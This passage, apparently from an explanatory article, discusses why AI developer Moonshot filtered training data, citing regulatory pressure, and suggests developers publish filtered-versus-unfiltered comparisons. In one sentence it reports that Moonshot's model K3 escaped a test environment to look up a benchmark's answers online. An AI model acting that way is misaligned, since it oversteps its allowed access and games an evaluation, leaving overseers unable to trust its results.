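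But Moonshot also had other motives. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had drawn attention by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company under that much scrutiny might filter its data regardless of what it thought of edits.

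Moonshot also published no comparison between its filter and an edit. At least one developer, then, still curates data when editing is easy, though it stopped well short of removing the capability. Whether it would have filtered more if editing had been harder is unknown. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions. If they published it for both open and closed models, along with the useful abilities that filtering removed, outsiders could begin to test whether developers of closed models filter less.
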